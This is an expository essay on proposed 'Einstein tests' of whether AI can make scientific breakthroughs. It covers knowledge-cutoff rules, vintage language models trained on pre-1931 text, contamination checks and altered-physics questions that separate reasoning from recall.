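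Wolf's claim that language models had not produced any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts is now dated. In May 2026 an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan calls this a real conceptual advance, although the AI combined ideas already in the literature. Wolf had expected machines to produce elegant proofs and had said in advance that these would not meet his standard. For the board game Go, that standard was inventing the game rather than playing it brilliantly, a comparison Hassabis also uses.

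Wolf's model of a discoverer is Copernicus, who contradicted everything he had read. Einstein in 1907 fits this model only in part. He accepted the fact, found in every textbook, that all bodies fall alike, but he thought it needed an explanation. That is closer to another ability on Wolf's list, making general proposals from tiny hints.

Hassabis added a cutoff date to his question at the All-In Summit in September 2025. According to the transcript in The Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025), he proposed giving a modern system a knowledge cutoff of 1901 and seeing whether it could come up with special relativity, as Einstein did in 1905. In February 2026 he changed the cutoff to 1911 and the target to general relativity.

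The host's transcript, *Fireside Chat* (2026), shows that Hassabis made this remark at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bangalore on 17 February. Zaruko's *The Einstein Test* (2026) also places it there, but 张 and Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) place it at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The New Delhi version probably comes from the same conversation, since the sentence Asia Business Daily quotes just before the remark, "My definition of AGI has never changed", is also in the Bangalore transcript. Hassabis spoke in New Delhi the next day, as IANS's *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth* (2026) reports, and made some of the same points at the summit, which would explain the confusion.

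Hassabis spoke of "maybe training an AI system with a knowledge cutoff of say 1911", and called this "the kind of test" that would show whether a system was a full AGI. (The transcript gives 1950 as the year Einstein found general relativity, presumably a mishearing of 1915.) Zaruko reports Hassabis's remark as a flat statement that a system that passes is AGI. Hassabis was giving an example in conversation, and did not say what the machine would be told, who would judge its answer or how many attempts it would get.

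### The rules in *Communications of the ACM*

Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, tried to settle such matters. Their article appeared in May 2026 in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), and the computer scientists David Harel and Peter Stone had joined the three original authors. It drops superintelligence and asks whether an AI system can produce transformative science. The test runs as follows:

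1. The developers submit the system's architecture, specification and training procedure to a testing team.
2. A committee of experts then chooses a historical breakthrough and assembles all the knowledge available before it, leaving out everything later. The system can train on this collection and return to it during the test, but has no other source of knowledge.
3. The testing team gives the system the unsolved problems that scientists of the time faced, without pointing to the facts that later proved crucial.
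4. Another team of experts acts as the system's research assistant. If the system asks for an experimental result that people of the time had or could have obtained, the team supplies it. Otherwise the team replies that the experiment is not feasible, and the system may design its own method, which the team must then have carried out.
5. The system runs until it says that it has succeeded, insists on a wrong answer, or gives up.
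6. The examiners verify the answer and compare it with the historical discovery. The system passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the original or supersedes it.

Ideally, a system that passes would then take a forward-looking test, in which it would receive everything known today and have to make a new breakthrough in a chosen field. This test would cost far more, and the examiners would have no historical answer to compare with its result.

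Because the developers submit their system before the committee chooses the discovery, they cannot tune it to that discovery. In 2025 Benrimoh and colleagues argued that the system should be given no hint that a solution exists, so that it can fail by giving up and concluding that there is none. They would also let the committee refuse an experiment that cost far more than the original discovery required.

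According to the 2025 paper, a system that fails the test might still make discoveries with modern data. Today's systems learn from enormous quantities of text, and much less survives from before 1905, so a system might fail because it had too little to learn from. Keeping later information out of the old text is also hard. 张 reports that one model that was supposed to know nothing after 1930 sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly.

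### How to ask without giving the answer away

Neutral guidance is harder to write than the rules suggest. For special relativity, Benrimoh and colleagues would challenge the system to explain time dilation (the slowing of moving clocks) or the behaviour of light. Einstein derived time dilation from his theory in 1905, and nobody measured it until 1938, so physicists of the time were not trying to explain it. A system asked to explain it learns from the question that moving clocks run slow.

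A test based on the events of 1907 has the same problem. An examiner could ask the system to make Newton's law of gravity agree with special relativity. That wording is neutral, but Poincaré and Minkowski did this without the equivalence principle. Asking instead why inertial and gravitational mass are equal would give away the most important clue, because much of Einstein's achievement was seeing that this old fact was relevant.

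The test therefore measures less than Wolf wanted, because he cared about finding the question and the examiners supply it. They can hardly avoid this, since the system needs a question to work on. But they could weaken the hint by giving the system a long list of puzzles that physicists discussed in 1907, most of them unrelated to gravity, and letting it choose.

### Which year to stop at

The machine's knowledge cutoff determines which discovery it still has to make. The two cutoff dates Hassabis proposed test different things, and neither is suited to testing for Einstein's "happiest thought."

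| Text ends in | The machine can already read | It still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| 1901 | Maxwell's theory of light, failed attempts to detect the Earth's motion through space, Eötvös's measurements of 1890 | Special relativity, and after that everything about gravity |
| September 1907 | All of the above, and special relativity | The equivalence principle, and its consequences for light and clocks |
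| 1911 | All of the above, the equivalence principle, and Minkowski's spacetime | Gravity as curved spacetime, and the field equations |

By 1911 the equivalence principle had been in print for more than three years. A model with a 1911 cutoff could read Einstein's whole argument of 1907 and, if the cutoff fell at the end of 1911, his prediction for starlight as well. If the model explained the principle well, that would show only that it could read and restate his argument.

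The 1911 cutoff tests whether a machine can get from the physics of that year to the field equations, which is still a hard test. The mathematics of curved spaces had been published, but nobody had used it to build a theory of gravity. The machine could, however, check its theory against Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had already published the part of the orbit's rotation they couldn't explain, about 43 seconds of arc per century, and a correct theory would reproduce that number.

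A test of the happiest thought needs a collection of texts that ends after Einstein published special relativity in September 1905 and before the *Jahrbuch* received his review in December 1907. The end of September 1907 is a good cutoff because the collection would then include a June 1907 paper on almost the same problem by Max Planck, the leading theoretical physicist in Germany. Planck noted that heat radiation has inertia and asked whether it also has weight. He thought it probably did not, in which case inertial and gravitational mass would not always be equal. A machine that reached the equivalence principle from these texts would have contradicted Planck's view.

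Scoring would be harder with this cutoff than with 1911. An expert could compare a machine's field equations with Einstein's, but the equivalence principle is a conjecture in words, and no measurement available in 1907 could confirm what it implied for light. Examiners would need criteria for what counts as understanding the principle to decide whether a machine had stated it or only something similar.

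### One success and no count of failures

Benrimoh and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a machine passing the test would at least match humanity's greatest intellectual achievements. They treat the great discoveries as a "labelled dataset", a set of problems with known answers. However, comparing a machine with people would also require knowing how often people succeed.

History doesn't provide that figure. At least five people worked seriously on new theories of gravity between 1911 and 1915: Einstein, Max Abraham, Gunnar Nordström, Gustav Mie and David Hilbert. Hilbert reached essentially the same field equations as Einstein at almost the same time, but only after hearing him lecture. If this counts as one success in five independent attempts, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 0.5 per cent to 72 per cent. Even that range is too precise,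 because the attempts were not independent and five may be the wrong denominator, since thousands of other physicists could have read the same journals and never tried.

The set of problems is also one-sided, because it includes only ideas that turned out to be right. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier attributed irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune. In 1859 he explained Mercury's orbit the same way, with a planet near the Sun. Others named it Vulcan, but it does not exist. Only Neptune would be on a list of breakthroughs. A machine that reasoned exactly as Le Verrier did would pass a test on Uranus's orbit but fail one on Mercury's.

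A machine can also attempt the test many times. If one run in a thousand ended with the field equations, nobody could say whether that was better or worse than the physicists of 1911 did. An examiner who knows the answer could also pick out the successful run, whereas Einstein had to recognise the right equations himself. The rules partly prevent this by making the system declare when it has finished, but they do not set the number of runs. The results could still rank machines against each other if all of them had the same text, questions and number of attempts.

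### A good theory that would fail

Benrimoh and colleagues count it as a strength of their test that a system either reproduces the breakthrough or does not. The work of Nordström, a Finnish physicist, shows what this leaves out. He published a theory of gravity in 1912 and a better version in 1913. It describes the gravitational field by a single number at each point, where Einstein's theory needs ten. The improved version agreed with special relativity, reduced to Newton's law where gravity is weak, conserved energy, and made bodies of every material fall alike. Einstein treated it as a serious rival to his own theory, and in 1914 he and the Dutch physicist Adriaan Fokker showed that it too could be written in terms of curved spacetime:

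R = k T

Here *R* is a single number that sums up the curvature at a point, *T* is a single number that sums up the matter there, and *k* is a constant. Another condition restricts the kind of curvature so that light takes the same paths as in flat spacetime.

Starlight therefore passes the Sun without bending. This is consistent with the equivalence principle, because a ray crossing a small cabin would still drop as Einstein calculated in 1907. Near the Sun, the curvature of space cancels this bending over the whole path, whereas in general relativity it doubles the bending.

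The evidence of early 1914 gave little reason to reject Nordström's theory. Astronomers needed to explain a turning of Mercury's orbit by 43 seconds of arc per century. Nordström's theory predicted about 7 in the opposite direction, but the theory Einstein and Grossmann had published in 1913 also failed, predicting only 18. Freundlich's thwarted eclipse expedition might have settled the question, which stayed open until the British measurements of 1919 ruled out Nordström's theory.

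A machine with a 1911 cutoff that produced Nordström's theory would fail, because the theory is neither equivalent to general relativity nor better. Yet the machine would have equalled some of the best work of 1913, when Nordström's theory was simpler than Einstein's and arguably just as well supported. The verdict would depend on what physicists learned in 1919.

The machine could try to avoid this by asking its research assistants for photographs of stars near the eclipsed Sun. Astronomers in 1911 had suitable telescopes and plates, so the rules would seem to entitle it to the result. The measured shift would refute Nordström's theory. It would also give the machine the correct value for the bending of light, which Einstein had to work out without such a measurement. Under the 2025 version, the committee could refuse the request on grounds of cost, since Einstein completed the theory without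 an eclipse, and that ruling could decide whether the machine passes.

According to 张's report, Mullainathan would judge AI systems on the simplicity and scope of their theories as well as on accurate prediction. Nordström's theory would rightly do well by that standard. A committee could apply the standard to each theory using only the evidence available at the cutoff, and record separately whether the machine's theory matched the historical one.

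Comparing formulas can also be too lenient, as the 1901 cutoff shows. Physicists then believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, but they had failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts how the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects shorten as they move through the ether, which would cancel the expected signal. By 1904 he had essentially the same equations that Einstein derived the following year without any ether. A machine that completed Lorentz's work could write down every formula of special relativity and still describe a universe with a single true time. Examiners who compared only the formulas would pass it, even though it had missed the relativity of simultaneity.

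## What happened when models trained only on old text were asked about gravity?

In the spring of 2026, Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, trained a language model on English text from before 1900 and gave it Einstein's free-fall and elevator thought experiments. Researchers call a model trained only on text from before a chosen date a vintage model, and this one was an early attempt at the kind of test Hassabis had proposed. Some of its answers described gravity and acceleration as locally equivalent, which is close to the equivalence principle. According to 张, whose report draws on a feature in *Nature*, the model failed in most cases. It could produce plausible physics, but it was usually imitating the phrasing of old texts. The value of its better answers depends partly on how Hla made the model, because modern knowledge could have entered at several stages.

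### How Hla built the model

The network has 3.3 billion parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. It first learned to predict about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of old text. Hla then trained it further on about 2,600 physics texts.

Hla's essay dates the physics texts to before 1900, but the model card for *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, which the physics models build on, gives their cutoff as 1905. A separate series, which includes *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, used nothing later than 1900. The five-year difference hardly matters for gravity, since Einstein did not think of the equivalence principle until 1907, but it does matter for quantum theory, because Planck introduced his energy quanta in December 1900.

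To answer questions, the model also needed examples of questions with good answers, called instruction data. Nobody in the nineteenth century wrote conversations with a machine, so Hla had a modern model write the examples. The set used to train the physics models contains 32,489 pairs, after those with strong opinions, political positions or moral judgements that did not fit the period were removed.

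The last stage was reinforcement learning. Each prompt described an observation that the physics of 1900 could not explain, such as radioactive decay, and the model had to work out why the old theory failed. The model never saw a correct answer. It wrote its own, a modern model scored it, and a program adjusted the first model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The judge, however, is a modern model with access to the correct answer. Suppose the vintage model attempts a problem about light a hundred times, writing 99 times that light is a wave in the ether and once that it comes in separate portions. If the judge rates that one answer higher, training will make such answers more common, so the modern model will have selected an idea that the vintage model produced. The card for an intermediate version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, lists problems on the photoelectric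 effect, the radiation of hot bodies and radioactive decay, but not gravity, so any help with the elevator problem was probably indirect.

Hla also chose which stage of the training to keep. The intermediate version comes from step 385, where its score on the physics problems peaked, and a later version did better. Choosing a version by its score is normal practice in machine learning, but it means that Hla's knowledge of the right answers influenced which model was kept.

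The model was also weak, scoring 0.14 on a measure of general ability, against 0.26 for a model trained on modern web text. Hla made other models with different cutoff dates, but comparing them shows little about the effect of the date, because the amount and kind of text changed too. *GPT-1905* learned from about 40 billion tokens, nearly twice as many as the 1900 model. Hla labelled *GPT-1964* "mostly useless" because its training text contained too many newspapers and it wrote only newspaper prose.

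An independent test gives a clearer idea of how weak the 1900 model was. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) gave several vintage models multiple-choice school science questions. Hla's base model scored 23.9 per cent on the harder questions, where guessing gets about a quarter right, and 36.7 per cent on the easier ones.

Some of this poor performance comes from the tests, which use modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote part of a common-sense test in the prose of around 1800, the score of Hla's base model rose from 32.3 to 36.0 per cent, while the scores of two modern models fell. Even so, a model that can barely do school science is unlikely to discover general relativity, and its failures provide very little evidence about what a stronger model could do.

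### What it made of free fall and the elevator

Hla's prompts described free fall and the elevator, and the model sometimes replied that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. On a generous reading, the model, trained on Victorian books, had reached the conclusion Einstein reached in 1907. No text from before 1900 contained that conclusion, so the model is unlikely to have copied it unless later text had slipped into the training data.

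The model's explanation of why light bends counts against the generous reading because it does not fit the equivalence principle. In this explanation, gravity bends light by pulling on the medium that carries it. That was a sensible idea in 1900, when physicists believed in the ether, and a medium that varies from place to place does bend light, as hot air over a road does on a summer day.

In the cabin that accelerates through empty space, the ray also reaches the far wall lower than it started, although there is no gravity there. An ether physicist would say that the light goes straight through the ether while the cabin rises past it. This mechanism differs from the one that bends the ray in a gravitational field, and nothing in the theory makes the two drops the same size. The drop in the gravitational field would depend on how strongly gravity acts on the ether, which could be any amount.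 Einstein had objected to this kind of double explanation in the case of the magnet and the wire.

The model stated the equivalence and then explained light in a way that ignored it. Someone who accepted the principle would have reasoned from the accelerating cabin to the one at rest. The physics of 1900 was sufficient for this. Working out that a ray must drop in an accelerating cabin requires knowing only that light takes time to cross it, and astronomers had established in the seventeenth century that light has a finite speed.

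The model did something similar with light and electrons. In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal, and their energy depends on the light's colour, not its brightness. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light carries energy in separate packets. 张 reports that Hla's model once answered that light breaks up into a multitude of mutually independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's idea, but the model did not develop it further. Einstein's proposal was useful because it came with a testable formula, in which a packet's energy is proportional to the light's frequency.

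A more basic limit of the gravity results, which even perfect answers would not remove, is that the prompts supplied the thought experiment. Einstein had to see for himself that the equal fall of all bodies mattered to his problem. A machine that is given the falling man or the elevator in its prompt only has to draw the conclusion, which the scene is built to suggest. The closed box is also contamination, since Einstein first described the man in the chest in 1916.

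Even so, "locally equivalent" can mean that no mechanical experiment can distinguish the two situations, or that no experiment of any kind can. The answer about the medium suggests that the model got at most as far as the weaker claim, about mechanical experiments.

The word "sometimes" also needs a number, because language models choose each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much, and Hla's card advises users that they may have to adjust it to get good results. If a model gives the right answer in 2 runs out of 100, a reader who sees only those two will greatly overestimate it. It would also help to know how often the same model calls two things equivalent when they are not, since a model that often claims equivalence will occasionally be right by luck.

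An examiner can also add true but irrelevant facts to the elevator prompt, such as the colour of the walls or the price of the cable, and see whether the answer changes. The conclusion depends only on the fact that all bodies fall alike, so a system that has followed the argument should ignore the additions. A system that is responding to the prompt's overall wording and subject will change its answer. Real discovery is harder in this respect, because a physicist in 1907 had thousands of true facts available, almost all of them irrelevant.

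Finally, the model can handle only 2,048 tokens at once, or roughly 1,500 words, and both the prompt and the answer have to fit, which leaves little room for reasoning. Benrimoh and colleagues would let a system go back to its library during the test, but this model could not process a single long article at once.

### Finding enough old text

The obvious remedy is a bigger model. The best known of the larger models is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. In September 2026, *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues) still counted it among the largest vintage models.

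Levine and colleagues cite Hassabis's question about general relativity as one reason for building such models. But talkie cannot be used to answer it, because by 1930 the theory was fifteen years old and popular books about it had been on sale for a decade. Talkie can be tested only on later discoveries. Levine and colleagues give the examples of Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and the patents for a helicopter and for the photocopying process.

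They have already found that models trained on pre-1931 text can write new programs in Python, a programming language from 1991, after seeing a few short examples. The models solved some of the problems when given a hundred attempts at each. As in Hla's elevator prompt, the user supplies the new idea and the model extends it.

TypewriterLM, the model from Luo and colleagues, comes closer to the date Hassabis chose. It has 7.24 billion parameters, and its training text ends in 1913, two years before Einstein's field equations. Luo and colleagues collected 54 billion tokens and trained the model on them about two and a half times over, because no more text was available. Almost 98 per cent of the tokens came from one collection of scanned books in Harvard's library. The scores below are percentages of the school science questions answered correctly, with two models trained on modern text for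 comparison.

| Model | Training text ends | Parameters (billions) | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's base model | 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7 | 23.9 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43.3 | 27.9 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8 | 35.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 | 50.8 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4 | 51.6 |

TypewriterLM does no better than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about a fifth as many parameters. Talkie, which is eight times the size of GPT-2 XL, is only moderately ahead of it. Modern developers train on trillions of tokens, but the supply of text from before 1913 is fixed. A test for Einstein's happiest thought, with a cutoff in September 1907, would leave even less text for training.

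Language is a further difficulty for this discovery. All these models learned from English sources, but Einstein and Planck published their work on relativity in German, as did many of the physicists they were answering. A model trained on Harvard's English books may have seen many accounts of Newton and almost nothing of the debate that troubled Einstein in 1907. For an Einstein test about gravity, a few shelves of the *Annalen der Physik*, the leading German physics journal, might help more than another billion tokens of novels and sermons.

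A cutoff also sets only the latest date of the training text. Digital Humanities Now's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) summarises an essay which points out that talkie is not a model of the year 1930, since it learned from everything up to that date. TypewriterLM's text begins in 1700, so it mixes physicists who thought light was a stream of particles, others who thought it was a wave, and many who had never heard of Maxwell. A physicist in 1907 knew which of these views were out of date, but a network that learns to predict all of them has to infer that from the text, and may answer a question with physics from an earlier century.

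### How the future gets in

Later text is hard to keep out of the training data because library dates are unreliable. Luo and colleagues found the worst problems with journals and other serials. A book's catalogue date is the year it was printed, but a serial's can be the year the series began, so a 1960s volume of a journal founded in 1890 can be dated 1890. They traced two of TypewriterLM's slips to such volumes, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and one about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964.

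This kind of error is especially bad for a test in physics. Scientific journals run for decades, and a single misdated volume from the 1920s could contain a full account of general relativity. Reprints can cause the same problem, since a later editor's foreword to Newton might explain where Einstein went further.

Scanned books often contain text that wasn't in the original, such as library stamps and notices from the companies that scanned them. Luo and colleagues mention an earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that would sometimes print "Digitized by Google". Luo and colleagues used rules to remove stamps, web addresses, publishers' details and similar text, and rejoined words that the scanning software had split. Better software makes fewer mistakes of this sort, but the newest programs for reading scanned pages are modern language models, which can fill a smudged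 line with text from their modern training data. According to Yakura and colleagues, the makers of talkie kept to older software for this reason and accepted more misspelt words.

Instruction data can introduce modern ideas even when a model's original training text is all old. Luo and colleagues argue that asking a modern model to write in an old style and deleting any modern facts is not enough, because the word choice and reasoning stay modern. The phrase "locally equivalent" from Hla's model shows why this matters. The restriction to small regions belongs to the textbook version of the equivalence principle, and Einstein did not state it that way in 1907. Perhaps the model reached the phrase by itself, but it would have seemed natural to both a modern teacher and a modern judge.

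TypewriterLM used a stricter method. Every answer in its instruction data had to come from a passage printed before 1913 and could use only words from that passage, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "this". A program removed any answer that broke the rule. A modern model wrote questions to fit the first thousand answers, and people checked them. The vintage model then learned from these examples to write questions itself, which produced nearly 288,000 more question-answer pairs.

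The result is cleaner, though modern models still selected which pairs to keep. Answer quality also suffered somewhat. When a modern model compared answers to 376 everyday requests, it judged the better TypewriterLM version superior to Hla's model in 46.5 per cent of cases, even though TypewriterLM is more than twice the size.

### How to tell whether a model knows too much

Researchers look for leaks in two ways. The first measures how surprising the model finds the description of an event: the lower the probability it gives to the text, the greater the surprise. The unit is bits per byte:

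surprise = −log₂ P(text) ÷ length of the text in bytes,

where P is the probability that the model assigns, and a byte is roughly one letter. If a description of 100 letters has a probability of one in 2¹⁰⁰, the surprise is 1 bit per byte. If the probability is one in 2¹⁵⁰, it is 1.5.

Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. It rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues saw a similar rise in several vintage models on a list of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, while a modern model's surprise stayed flat. The cutoffs therefore had an effect, but these figures are averages over decades, and a handful of leaked articles would not shift them.

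The second way is to question the models. Luo and colleagues asked each one about 1,744 events and had a modern model check whether the answer gave the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. By this strict standard, Hla's instruction-tuned model recalled none of 1,246 events from after its cutoff, talkie recalled none of 1,025, and one version of TypewriterLM recalled about one of 1,168.

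That sounds reassuring until one looks at the events the models ought to have known. Hla's model recalled only 5.6 per cent of those from before 1900, that TypewriterLM version 6.2 per cent of those from before its cutoff, and talkie 34.5 per cent. A model with such a poor memory will fail to report most of what has leaked into it. If TypewriterLM recalled leaked events as often as legitimate ones, a single hit would suggest

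1 ÷ 0.062 ≈ 16

leaked events, and the true figure could be higher, since an event that slipped in through one stray volume is harder to remember than one that fills a shelf. A smaller model from the London texts had no leaks at all, but it had no correct answers about its own period either.

Outside this test, Talkie, the model with the best memory, has shown more knowledge of events after 1930. Besides the answers about the 1950s that 张 mentions, Luo and colleagues note that it correctly named the American president of 1936. Levine and colleagues' description of vintage models as "contamination-free by construction" is fair for their Python test, since nobody wrote about Python before 1931, but it is too strong for history or physics.

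An event list is also the wrong check for an Einstein test, because it can reveal whether a model has information about a treaty or a war, but not whether its training text included the idea that gravity bends starlight. A direct check would ask the model about the eclipse of 1919, or have it complete sentences from later textbooks on gravity and compare how well it predicts them with how well it predicts invented physics in the same style. For a physics discovery, this would be more informative than many questions about presidents, though it could still miss leaked material that the model had absorbed but could not recite.

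### The Chronologic results

Even if the text were clean, a model's failure would mean something only if the model were good enough at answering questions. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) is the most thorough measurement of this ability so far. It contains 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Some require a model to fill a gap in a passage, and others to supply a fact or draw an inference. The hardest require it to write what a particular kind of person would have written, such as an Indian historian of the 1920s.

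The examiners scored the models in two ways. In the first, they compared the probability a model gave to the historical answer with the probabilities it gave to wrong or anachronistic ones, without having it write anything. Talkie did best, picking the right text for the gap in 39.5 per cent of cases, against 18.2 per cent for its sister model trained on the web and 10.8 per cent for Qwen 2.5 72B, which is more than five times as large. A model clearly learns from old text which sentences belong to the period.

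In the second, the model has to write its own answer, and the order reversed. These are scores out of 100 for talkie's instruction-tuned version and for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model of 2026:

| Kind of question | talkie | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a gap | 6.3 | 93.0 |
| Knowledge and inference | 22.6 | 96.1 |
| Writing as someone of the period | 32.9 | 71.4 |

The model talkie did worse than GPT-6 Astra even at matching the style of the year a question specified. Its answers read on average as if they were written about 13 years too late, while GPT-6 Astra's were off by four years. Underwood and colleagues suspect that talkie leans towards the later years because more of its training text comes from them.

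An Einstein test requires a model to state a theory, work out what follows from it and notice when something is wrong. A vintage model may be unable to do any of this even if it assigns sensible probabilities to other people's sentences. Yakura and colleagues encountered the same weakness when they used talkie in an experiment with human volunteers. They designed the experiment around short prediction tasks partly because they expected talkie to lose track of a long conversation.

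The first kind of score may still be useful for gravity, because it works even for a model that cannot write a coherent page. An examiner could describe the falling man and then measure the probability the model assigns to several continuations, including the equivalence principle, Planck's view that heat radiation has no weight, and the ether explanation of bending light. A model that gave the equivalence principle the highest probability across many wordings would show some sensitivity to the argument. However, the examiner would have supplied the idea as well as the scene, so this would test whether the model can recognise the principle rather than find it.

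Underwood and colleagues suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may be modern models that reflect on what they write, rather than models with no knowledge of the present. That approach may be better for a history lesson, but it does not help with an Einstein test, which depends on the model not knowing later physics. Yakura and colleagues point out that telling a modern model to act as if its knowledge stopped at an earlier date does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly related to the question. GPT-6 Astra can write convincingly in the style of 1907, but its training text included the equivalence principle.

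## How can a model that has already read Einstein be tested?

A strong language model of 2026 can explain Einstein's elevator thought experiment fluently. That shows little by itself, because the model could be repeating one of the many explanations in its training text. Training a model only on old text removes this doubt, but the vintage models built so far are too weak for their failures to mean much. Other researchers have therefore designed tests for models that have already read the answer.

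Harder textbook questions don't solve the problem. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check answers that six benchmarks (sets of test questions) had counted as wrong. Most of the faults were in the benchmarks. One grading program gave no marks for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had the same value written as √6P/18. On the three benchmarks drawn from existing exercises and exams, the model was at fault in only 4 of 152 cases. After corrections, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored between 90 and 95 per cent on all three.

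These corrected scores may be slightly too high. The physicists dropped questions they judged faulty, and on four of the six benchmarks they checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every time, so a wrong answer that matched a wrong key would still have counted as correct. But a leading model should now be expected to answer a well-posed physics problem correctly, whether by reasoning or by remembering. The audit is also a reason to be careful with low scores on older physics tests.

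### Less familiar problems about falling

One remedy is to ask about a situation where the equivalence principle gives the answer but the standard explanation doesn't mention it.

Suppose a car accelerates forwards at 2 metres per second squared, with a helium balloon tied to its floor by a string. Many people expect the balloon to lean backwards, as the passengers do, but it leans forwards. By the equivalence principle, the acceleration has the same effect inside the car as an extra gravitational field pointing backwards. Added to the Earth's field, it tilts the direction of "down" towards the rear by an angle whose tangent is

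2 ÷ 9.8 ≈ 0.20,

which is about 12 degrees. A weight on a string hangs along the new "down", so it leans backwards by 12 degrees. A balloon is lighter than air and floats the opposite way, so it leans forwards by the same angle.

Or take a bucket with a small hole in its side, 20 centimetres below the surface of the water. While someone holds the bucket still, the water leaves at a speed of

√(2gh) = √(2 × 9.8 × 0.2) ≈ 2 metres per second.

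If they drop the bucket, the leak stops, because the water and the bucket fall together and the water no longer presses on the sides. If they throw it straight up and air resistance is negligible, the leak stops as soon as the bucket leaves their hands, because the bucket is in free fall on the way up too. *Teaching Electromagnetism in elementary physics or upper high school courses* (2025) has a similar problem about a ball on a spring that hangs out of a cylinder. When someone throws the device towards the ceiling, the spring pulls the ball in during the ascent.

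These are good questions for a student who knows the elevator thought experiment but hasn't seen them before. They are weaker tests of a language model, because physics teachers have published the solutions to both many times. Any new variation will also end up in the training text if it becomes popular. Changing the laws of physics in the question is a more lasting solution.

### A world where wood falls faster than iron

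In an imagined world, the ratio of gravitational to inertial mass is 1 for iron and 1.2 for wood, and the rest of mechanics is unchanged. A heavy iron cabin is falling freely, with the air pumped out. Inside, a wooden ball is released 1 metre above the floor. What does the ball do?

A model that recites "free fall means weightlessness" will answer that the ball floats. To find out what really happens, one can use an equation from *Einstein's Equivalence Principle in Nonrelativistic Quantum Mechanics* (2025). If the cabin accelerates downwards at *a*, the upward acceleration of a body relative to the cabin is

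a − (gravitational mass ÷ inertial mass) × g.

The cabin is made of iron, so it falls at 9.8 metres per second squared. For the wooden ball this gives

9.8 − 1.2 × 9.8 = −1.96 metres per second squared.

The minus sign means that the ball sinks towards the floor. It gets there after

√(2 × 1 ÷ 1.96) ≈ 1.0 second.

An iron ball released beside it would float. In a heavy wooden cabin, the wooden ball would float and the iron ball would rise to the ceiling.

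The other falling problems change too. *Einstein's elevator and the principle of equivalence* (2025) describes a school lesson in which a spring balance in a falling elevator read zero. In the altered world, a balance holding a wooden block in the falling iron cabin would still show a sixth of the block's usual weight, because the effective pull on the wood drops from 1.2*g* to 0.2*g*. If water had the same ratio as wood, it would keep leaking from a heavy iron bucket as the bucket fell, at about 40 per cent of its original speed.

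The equivalence principle is false in this world. Wood and iron released together reach the floor together in a laboratory that accelerates through empty space, but the wood arrives first in a gravitational field, so dropping a ball of each is enough to tell the laboratories apart. Changing the cabin's acceleration doesn't restore the principle, because wood floats only in a cabin that accelerates downward at 1.2*g* and iron only in one that does so at *g*.

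The question tests whether a model's conclusion depends on the right fact. Einstein's falling man feels no weight because all bodies fall alike, so anyone who follows the argument will see that changing this fact changes the conclusion. But a model that is told the two ratios can get the answer in three lines from Newton's second law without considering the equivalence principle. A better version would leave out mass and include, among other details, that in this world a wooden ball takes 0.41 seconds to fall 1 metre and an iron one takes 0.45 seconds. The tester would then ask whether a passenger in a falling cabin could tell the cabin from one floating in empty space. The model would have to work out that the two times matter.

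Each altered question should also have a matching version with ordinary physics. Otherwise a model could do well by assuming that a strange question has a strange answer. With equal numbers of each version, a model that always says the ball floats, or always says it sinks, gets half the questions right.

### How models have done on altered problems

The mildest change to a problem alters only its numbers. *ABench-Physics* (2025) compared four models on fixed problems and on problems whose constants varied. Accuracy fell by 22.5 per cent on average, which the paper attributes to pattern matching. However, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ABench-Physics gave a model credit only if it solved every variant of a problem. A model that remembered nothing and solved any variant with a probability of 0.8 would solve three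 in a row only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Some of the drop could therefore come from ordinary unreliability rather than pattern matching.

Changing the facts of a problem gives clearer evidence. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), the leading models of the time solved well-known logic puzzles almost perfectly but did much worse when small changes to the wording changed the answer. Many of their wrong answers were solutions to the original puzzle, which is the same mistake as saying that the wooden ball floats. Prompts that asked for structured reasoning helped, but the models still did worse on the changed puzzles.

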